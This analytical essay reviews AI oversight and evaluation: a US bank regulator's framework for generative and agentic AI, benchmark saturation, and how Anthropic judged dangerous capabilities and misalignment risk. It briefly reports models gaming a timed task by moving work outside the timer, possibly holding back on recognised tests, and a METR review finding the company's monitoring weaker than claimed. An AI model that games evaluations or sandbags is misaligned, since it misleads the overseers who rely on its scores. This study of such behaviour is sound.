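The OCC issued its own framework for examiners on 4 November 2026. The title of its Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is misleading because the term usually means AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. The OCC took its usage from Executive Order 14434, where the term covers whatever federal law previously called artificial intelligence, along with that technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The OCC's examples include a simple rules-based agent. The agency disclosed that it prepared the framework with the help of AI tools and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

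Because Bulletin 2026-13 covers other AI models, the new framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems. The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars. The right-hand column below applies them to the loan officers' assistant.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | A possible example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | It may draft letters but not send them |
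| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | A bad summary could lead to an unjustified refusal |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | An officer approves each letter, and the assistant can't open unrelated accounts |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | A named manager receives the error reports |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Staff can switch it off and write summaries themselves |
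| Assurance | Whether there is evidence that the controls keep working | Tests and audits check whether officers really read the letters |

Testing belongs to the assurance pillar. How broad, rigorous, frequent and independent it should be may depend on how material the use is, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The model risk component treats some existing validation principles as useful but lets banks adapt them to systems that change quickly, give varying outputs or depend on a vendor's continuous updates. These traits are among the main reasons the assistant is hard to validate. The monitoring component covers average performance and rare failures that could cause serious harm. Covering rare failures matters because none may appear in the 500 summaries checked.

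The OCC also offers an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The tier may depend on the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it. Relevant factors include whether a mistake can be reversed, how sensitive the data are and what the system has permission to do. Technical sophistication matters less, so in the OCC's example, a simple agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

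On this approach, the bank's language model might rank low when it answers questions about internal policy, higher when it drafts letters for an officer to approve, and higher still if it could refuse loans without review. Its score on a general benchmark would be the same in all three uses. Sorting by consequence therefore seems much more sensible than sorting by technology, as the April footnote does. But the bank must know how the model is used, and the loan officer who asks it about an applicant's creditworthiness has moved it to a riskier use without telling the bank.

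The framework creates no new requirements for banks, so they don't have to reach any test score. Schroeder notes that banks still usually follow such guidance closely. The OCC intends to update the framework regularly.

### The dispute over exclusion

Supporters of the exclusion think that applying a method designed for credit scores to language models would create a lot of paperwork and little useful evidence. The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance as making room for responsible innovation. Even the critical opinion piece in American Banker accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models had created uncertainty and slowed careful projects. The exclusion also makes it harder for a bank to present a validation designed for credit scores as proof that its chatbot is safe.

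SR 11-7 already had a fallback for models that the usual tools couldn't test, which weakens the argument about poor fit. A bank that lacked the necessary data, for example, was supposed to pay more attention to the model's limitations and tell senior management about them. It could restrict the model's use or rely on other methods as well. That is decent advice for a language-model assistant, so the agencies could have kept such systems in scope and pointed banks to it.

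They may have doubted that examiners and banks would use the flexibility. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though the agencies called it guidance. A compliance department that reads a text as a rule tends to carry out every step, even steps that make no sense for the system.

The critics mainly object to removing an ill-fitting framework without replacing it. The American Banker piece raises particular concern about agents. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and an independent validator, but when one agent's output becomes the next agent's input, an error can pass through several systems before anyone notices. The piece cites a Galileo AI finding that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours, but it doesn't describe the set-up, so the figure shows at most that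 errors can spread quickly. The piece also cites a more relevant Deloitte report, which found that nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years but only 21% had a mature way of governing them.

State attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the exclusion, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Scrapping those policies could matter more than changing the footnote, since a broader scope achieves little if examiners can't easily object to what they find.

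Others see less need for new guidance. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have usable tools. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours a lighter touch for low-risk uses. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that regulators find definitive guidance impractical while the technology is changing so fast, but insists that banks still have to deal with the risks.

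Stanley is right about the banks' obligations, and the exclusion removed less than its critics sometimes suggest, because SR 26-2 isn't enforceable for any model. Validators inside banks probably lost the most. They could cite SR 11-7 when a business unit wanted to launch a model without a proper check, but after April they had no equivalent federal text for language models. The OCC's framework partly restores that support at national banks, and the state guide may do the same at state-chartered ones, but each bank still has to work out for itself how many summaries to read and what counts as a serious error.

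## Benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

A bank choosing a language model for its loan officers would probably look at published benchmark scores first. Those scores help only if they differ by more than chance would produce, and on many well-known benchmarks the best models' scores no longer do.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, was a standard way to compare language models for years. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models now score above 90% on it. Researchers moved on to harder tests such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September 2026 because it was saturated too.

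### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation. In both, the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable. On a saturated benchmark, those scores are also close to the highest that can be expected, while on a stagnated one they still have plenty of room to improve.

Models that score about the same on a benchmark can separate again later. In their slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, where models cluster below the maximum score until a breakthrough in model design separates them. It would be a mistake to discard a benchmark merely because this year's models are tied on it.

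The definition leaves out human performance because good human baselines are often missing, and because two models can both beat people while one is still clearly better than the other.

### How the saturation index works

Akhtar and colleagues turn the definition into a number between 0 and 1, using the scores of the first and fifth models on a leaderboard, s₁ and s₅. The benchmark has n questions.

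They start with the standard error, which is roughly how far a score would move if the test had used a different set of similar questions:

SE(s) = √[s(1 − s) / n_eff], where n_eff = n^α

With α = 1, this is the textbook formula. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5 by default, so they treat a test with 400 questions as if it had 20. They chose this because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and they didn't want the biggest ones to look unsaturated merely because of their size.

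Next, they combine the two standard errors and divide the gap between the models by the result:

SE_Δ = √[SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

The index is then S = exp(−R²). If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. If the gap is twice its standard error, S is about 0.02.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 0.92 and the fifth scores 0.88. The gap is 0.04 whatever α is, but the index changes enormously:

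| α | Effective number of questions | SE_Δ | R | S | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.423 | 0.09 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.095 | 0.42 | 0.84 | High |
| 1 | 400 | 0.021 | 1.89 | 0.03 | Low |

Akhtar and colleagues define saturation below 0.01 as very low, up to 0.3 as low, up to 0.7 as moderate and up to 0.9 as high. These levels don't match the usual test of statistical significance, which requires R to be above 1.96. In the last row, R is 1.89, so the two models are not significantly different even though the benchmark's saturation is "low".

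Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their results depend on these choices by changing one setting at a time:

| Change from the default | Rank correlation with the default | Benchmarks that stay in the same bin |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the top three models instead of five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| α = 0 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α = 1 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The benchmarks' labels often change with α, but their order mostly holds. As the worked example shows, raising α shrinks every standard error, which lowers every benchmark's index. The order can still shift because a higher α has a bigger effect on larger tests.

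A more basic problem is that the index doesn't measure whether scores are near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best model's score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leader always counts as having reached it. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions, gets an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this case as stagnation. The index is therefore a decent measure of how tightly the leaders are bunched, but someone still has to look at the scores to see whether they are bunched near the ceiling or well below it.

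### The study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with public documentation, clear scoring and reasonably current results, and any benchmark taken from the reports had to appear in at least five. They also searched highly cited papers and added benchmarks to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. The final set had 60 benchmarks, and 23 researchers recorded each one's age, size, format and other properties.

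Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high. The selection favours popular benchmarks, so these figures don't estimate saturation among AI benchmarks in general. The count of 29 also depends on α. At α = 1, no benchmark's index could rise and fewer than a fifth would keep their label, so the count would probably be much lower.

However, α = 1 may be too optimistic, because the textbook formula accounts only for chance in which questions are on the test. Leaderboards can also differ in their prompts and grading, and adding questions doesn't remove those differences. The right value for most benchmarks is probably between the two settings.

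Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, rising from 42.9% of those released in the past two years to 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend wasn't statistically significant, but age had one of the most consistent effects in a regression that included all the properties together. This could plausibly be because developers keep tuning their models against the same fixed test, though the study can't show that it is.

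The number of questions was the other consistent predictor, and larger tests were less saturated. This result follows partly from the formula. If the benchmark in the worked example had 10,000 questions and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.84 to 0.41 at the default setting. More questions do make it easier to tell models apart, so the advice to write longer tests is sound, but it doesn't depend on this study.

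Several popular remedies for saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks that ask for a written answer were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice or other fixed answers. Multilingual benchmarks appeared less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average, which may explain the difference. Expert-written benchmarks, however, were less saturated than others of similar age.

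Akhtar and colleagues also found no benefit from keeping test questions private, and they advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Even if private and public tests saturate equally fast, a score of 95% is more believable on private questions that the model can't have seen in training than on public ones.

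### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test meant to stay hard for much longer. The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 2,500 questions from academics in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Scale Labs describes the aim as "the last academic exam of its kind for AI".

The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that the exam's organisers tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8%. These scores were low partly because the exam consisted of questions that models of that generation had already failed, so 8% was not a fair estimate of how often o1 could answer an expert's question.

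Google's Gemini 3 later reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That model could use tools, so the first and last results aren't strictly comparable, but scores on a test meant to be the last of its kind rose from 8% to 74.2% in under two years.

It isn't clear how much room models have left to improve on Humanity's Last Exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts check all 2,500 of its questions and found 668 that were sound as written. They corrected another 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689, in some cases because experts disagreed or the question needed unusual assumptions. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version. On questions where the original wording or answer was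 wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points.

Some of that gain may be circular, because Zhai and colleagues used language models to help find errors and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but the corrections could still favour answers that models tend to give. The study also comes from Alibaba, which develops language models. Even so, the number of faulty questions is hard to dismiss, and a wrong answer key penalises models that answer correctly.

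The doubtful questions also affect the latest score. If Anthropic used the full exam, 74.2% is 1,855 correct answers. Zhai and colleagues could confirm only 1,811 questions, including those they corrected. At least 44 of the model's answers marked correct must then be to questions that the experts couldn't settle. Those answers may well be right, but nobody knows whether a perfect model would score 85% or 95% on this exam.

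Humanity's Last Exam also shows that a benchmark can have a low saturation index even though many of its questions are faulty. In the data of Akhtar and colleagues, the first and fifth models were 11.4 points apart and the index was 0.22, which made the exam one of the healthier benchmarks by that measure. The index's default setting also makes the exam look less precise than it is, because it treats the 2,500 questions as 50. That gives a standard error of 9.3 points, and by the usual test of significance the first and fifth models would count as tied. With all 2,500 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points, and the gap between the two models is nearly nine times that.

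### HLE-Diamond

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its index. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies one attempt per question without tools, so these scores can't be compared with the 74.2%.

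Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning half of the test, but on the knowledge half they score 58% and 50%. By the textbook formula, their overall gap of 4 points is 1.9 standard errors, just short of statistical significance. The 8-point gap in knowledge is about 2.5 standard errors. A buyer who saw only the totals might call the models tied, but the knowledge scores give someone who wants a model for looking up obscure facts a reason to prefer Claude Opus 5.5.

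Replacing several tests at once can change the measured gap between models. The best open-weights model (one that others can download) was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index, but the gap was 12 points on the October version. Saturation can't explain all of the increase, because the new index gives weight to different skills, but the old tests clearly failed to show some differences. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) similarly found a 17-point gap between two models that roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index.

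Another way to make a test useful again is to remove the questions every good model gets right. Artificial Analysis did this with CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, by dropping the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. The remaining 40 leave much more room for improvement. But the top two scores, 72% and 69%, now differ by about one question, and a model that started failing the removed problems would no longer lose marks.

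### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google researchers released a benchmark of 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, *Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

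The questions in Humanity's First Exam come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). This lets the researchers measure whether a model can do a task consistently, even when the question changes slightly.

On a single try, the top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated runs and related questions, the same five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, and the lowest of the five scored 80.5%.

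Much of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are random, will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). So the lower score needn't mean the model has an additional weakness. It shows how a 3% error rate adds up over repeated use, which is easy to overlook when the reported score is 97%.

Requiring consistency also spreads out the models' scores. If we treat the scores above as ordinary accuracies, the saturation index at α = 0.5 is about 0.85 for single tries and about 0.48 for the consistency score. This calculation is rough because Akhtar and colleagues designed the index for simpler scores, but it suggests that a benchmark can become much less saturated without adding harder questions.

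Kelly and colleagues chose each original question because at least one of five models available in mid-2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this selection makes the models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with it than with text. These failures should therefore concern a bank whose assistant reads scanned payslips more than one whose loan files are all text.

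### When a saturated benchmark means the task is solved

Saturation is sometimes good news. If a benchmark measures a clearly defined skill well and all the leading models score near the top, Akhtar and colleagues accept that the models may have mastered the skill. In that case nobody needs a harder test of it, and a buyer can choose the cheapest model that does the job even though the benchmark can't rank the leaders.

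This is a strong objection to treating every saturated benchmark as a failure of measurement. Someone seeking assurance usually wants to know whether a system is good enough, but the index was built to rank systems against their rivals.

Math-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the top five models in the study scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Suppose a publisher wants a model to check the answers in its textbooks. The best score means 4 wrong answers out of 500, so if the textbook problems are similar, the publisher can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 2%. This evidence would be just as useful if twenty other models had the same score. Whether 2% is acceptable depends on the job, since it would allow up to 200 mistakes in a book with 10,000 answers.

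But the calculation assumes that the model hasn't seen the test, and Akhtar and colleagues list Math-500 as contaminated, so some of the 99.2% may come from memorized answers. They found documented problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, including leaked questions, wrong answers and ambiguous wording. So the objection is right about valid benchmarks, but a high score is poor evidence that a benchmark is valid.

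Faulty tests can also hide that models have solved a task. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working code. Models could be stuck below 100% on such a test even with nothing left to learn from it.

Akhtar and Reuel think the worst case is a saturated benchmark with known validity problems, because it gives people false confidence that a question about a model's abilities is settled. They are particularly concerned about regulations that contain fixed lists of benchmarks, because officials often can't update the lists as fast as the tests become outdated. The stakes are even higher when the saturated tests measure hacking skill.

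For a less dangerous skill, there is little reason to delete a valid test once models have passed it. The publisher could run 500 new problems every time its vendor updates the model. If the score fell from 99% to 94%, the publisher would know that something had gone wrong, even though the test no longer identified the best model.

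## Dangerous-capability tests that models have outgrown

On tests of hacking or of help with biological weapons, unlike on most benchmarks, a low score is reassuring, because it suggests that people couldn't use the model to do much harm. AI companies have relied on such results when deciding how tightly to guard a model. By early 2026 the best models scored too high to provide this reassurance, and the companies had to find other grounds for calling them safe.

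### The logic of a rule-out test

A rule-out test is one where people take a low score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A high score leaves open whether the model has that capability. Similarly, someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but someone who swims the length easily may still tire after half a mile.

The same reasoning appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Most of the company's tests were "rule-out" tests. Anthropic concludes that a model lacks a capability if it misses the target on such a test, but if the model reaches the target, Anthropic concludes only that the test can no longer rule the capability out. To show that a model does have the capability, the company uses "rule-in" tests, which require consistent success on more worrying tasks.

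A low score is evidence that a model can't do a dangerous task only if any model that could do it could also do the test task. Testers must also elicit the model's best performance, which is difficult, and a model that recognises the test may hold back. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to make a small program run faster. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic treats a 200-fold gain as equal to 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold gain as equal to 40, so changing the scaffold moved the same model from below the 8-hour mark to above the 40-hour mark.

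### Safeguards that depended on test scores

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Until February 2026, it sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required stronger safeguards for any model that crossed a capability threshold. A model would cross the AI research threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The company would then have to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from the model pursuing its own goals. A model would cross another threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Google adopted policies with a similar structure.

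Such a policy is attractive because it commits a company before it knows which model will cross the line or how much a delay would cost. But outsiders can't hold the company to its commitment without a test that shows whether a model has crossed the line. Test scores were also never the only basis for the decision, which Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made after receiving the results and an internal critique of them.

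### Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it admitted that many of these tests no longer worked. The model did so well on the AI research tasks that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out the next capability threshold. It relied instead on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher with the scaffolds then available or expected soon, though some thought it could come close with a powerful enough scaffold.

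A survey can pick up problems that no scored task covers, such as a model losing track of a project after three days. But this one was small, and the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the release but thought the system for making that decision had broken down. He said every other developer's system was worse.

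The automated biology tests for the higher weapons threshold were largely saturated too. Anthropic turned to experts who probed the model for dangerous help and to trials comparing people working with and without it. In a trial of creative biology, people with the model did about twice as well, but experts did not broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic also conceded that its hacking benchmarks could no longer track progress. Its policy had no formal threshold for hacking, so the admission triggered no safeguard.

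Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested Opus 4.6. It considered the risk small, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. That argument is a little circular if some of the evidence came from tests that used the same software.

### Mythos Preview and the tests that replaced Cybench

Cybench is a set of 40 "capture the flag" problems from hacking competitions, in which the contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the problems Anthropic gave it, with 30 attempts at each. This is a generous measure, since a model that succeeds on only 10% of attempts has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 (1 − 0.9³⁰). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved each of the 35 problems it tried on all ten attempts,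 so its score doesn't show how far its skill extends beyond these problems.

The newer tests use flaws in real software, or whole simulated networks. The table combines details from Anthropic and from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence.

| Test | What the model has to do | Result for Mythos Preview | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve competition problems | 100% | No room left to improve |
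| CyberGym | Trigger 1,507 known software flaws from short descriptions | 83% | About 5% of the descriptions are too vague |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known browser crashes into working attacks | Far ahead of earlier models | Some of the browser's defences are missing |
| ExploitGym | Use 898 known flaws to run its own code | A large improvement on earlier models | Perhaps only 65% of the flaws allow it |
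| CyScenarioBench | Complete an attack from start to finish | 29.2% | Private, so outsiders can't check it |

In the Firefox test, the model starts from one of 50 kinds of crash and has to copy a secret file. Anthropic ran 250 trials, but almost every success used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model started from. The score is therefore much less informative than one from 250 independent trials. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. It could exploit four bugs in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one.

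Outside testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert over ten hours. It failed on a network that simulated industrial equipment, but its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. Anthropic therefore treated the outside results as a lower bound on the model's abilities. Epoch AI notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later saw the released version complete Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no other model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

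Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic chose it mainly after seeing the model find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Those exploits are much closer to rule-in evidence than any Cybench score is.

### Were Mythos's hacking skills overstated?

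Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about the same on several benchmarks and had caused no catastrophe. In its June review, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploiting known flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is somewhat uncertain.

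Epoch AI said the dispute arose partly because the tests people first used to compare the two models were saturated. Some testers had also used the weaker early version of Mythos Preview.

Finding flaws in source code is a separate skill from exploiting them, and Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark that tests it. Epoch AI instead looked at 21 organisations and found that their reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models in this work, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

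Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked code library whose maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. But curl may just have had few flaws left, so I wouldn't put much weight on this result. Epoch AI's overall view is that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws and an uncertain one in finding them, and this still fits the evidence better than either alarm or dismissal.

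### Less confidence about automated AI research

On Anthropic's AI research tasks, Mythos Preview passed the marks for 4 and 8 hours of human work every time, and the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that had one. In some runs it earned a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by moving the computation to a part of the program that wasn't timed. Anthropic excluded those runs. It accepted that the tasks no longer showed the model was below the threshold, and didn't use them for its decision.

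Anthropic looked instead for signs that AI progress was speeding up. Its threshold was now AI that either replaces all the company's researchers at a competitive cost or roughly doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into one score per model and compared recent improvement with earlier improvement. Recent improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where Anthropic split the data. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to score Mythos Preview accurately, so this method has some of the same problem as the old tests.

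Anthropic attributed the faster progress to human researchers, based on interviews whose details it mostly kept confidential. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive. But testing new ideas also takes computing power, and Anthropic estimated that productivity would have to rise about another tenfold, to roughly 40 times its original level, to double the rate of progress. If the rate of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, that estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds progress up by only about 30%. This result depends heavily on the exponent, since at 0.5 a fourfold gain would already double the rate.

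In a new survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolds. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had at the previous release, but it didn't do so.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, mainly because of everyday experience with the model. After one optimisation task, for example, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a lucky measurement, which a good researcher wouldn't do. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Its everyday experience is evidence, and may well be better evidence than the old tasks, but outsiders can check very little of it.

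### Mythos 5, Mythos 5.2 and judgement by comparison

Claude Mythos 5 followed in June 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by Epoch AI, it was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploiting flaws, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%, so this test could still separate the models.

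METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one (METR, 2026). From the wider evidence, METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR (2026) based its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

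Anthropic has also judged some models by comparing them with others. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risk therefore remained low. Anthropic later described Opus 5's research abilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5 and its weapons risk as no higher. This shortcut is sensible when the comparison is reliable, but any mistake about the first model carries over to the next.

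In the November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its higher weapons threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

### From thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic adopted the third version of its scaling policy in February 2026, the month it released Opus 4.6. It must still address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but the thresholds no longer correspond to AI Safety Levels. Anthropic instead publishes regular risk reports, which estimate the overall risk from all its models after accounting for safeguards. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to explain how the model changes the estimate.

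The best argument for the change is that harm depends on more than a model's capabilities. A capable model behind a strong filter may be safer than a weaker one with no filter. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier. A capability test would not have found that gap.

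However, a statement that overall risk is "low" is much harder to contradict than a missed threshold, and Anthropic writes the reports about itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the new policy abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The remaining thresholds can also change, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons.

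The section on automated research in Anthropic's first risk report argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion.

Fixed thresholds were failing because nobody could tell whether a model had crossed them. But Anthropic could have kept them by treating a threshold as crossed whenever its tests could no longer rule that out. It had done something close to this for Opus 4.6, when it wrote a sabotage risk report to the standard the higher threshold required without first settling whether the model had reached it. This approach can force a company to pay for safeguards it doesn't need, which is probably why few companies would want it for every risk.

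### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Evaluators can also replace a saturated test by measuring what people can do with a model's help. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group had AI models, while the comparison group relied on the internet. The tasks resembled steps in producing a virus from genetic material. The trial directly tests a worry behind many weapons safeguards, that a model could give a beginner the skills of a trained biologist.

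The models made no significant difference. About 5.2% of the AI group (roughly four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (roughly five). So few people succeeded that, by a standard approximation, the result is compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by nearly 80% to almost tripling it.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have provided a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm.

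Language models already scored well on written biology tests when the trial took place, which supports the point that a high score on a rule-out test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Handling cells and samples takes practice that a chatbot can't supply.

But the trial ran from June to August 2025 and came out in February 2026. By then Anthropic alone had released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and it announced Mythos Preview two months later. The trial is in effect another rule-out test, and its result was already out of date when it was published. Any trial result may stop applying when the model changes, but a finding of no effect is especially likely to. If the models of mid-2025 had clearly helped novices, stronger successors would almost certainly help them too. Since they didn't, the trial provides little evidence about whether the successors would.

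Developers face the same delay on a smaller scale. Anthropic's trials take so long that it runs them on an earlier version of a model and uses automated tests to check that the final version has similar abilities. As those tests saturate, the check becomes less reliable.

### METR's reviews of the August report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals the company didn't intend. Anthropic had rated this risk low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

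They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

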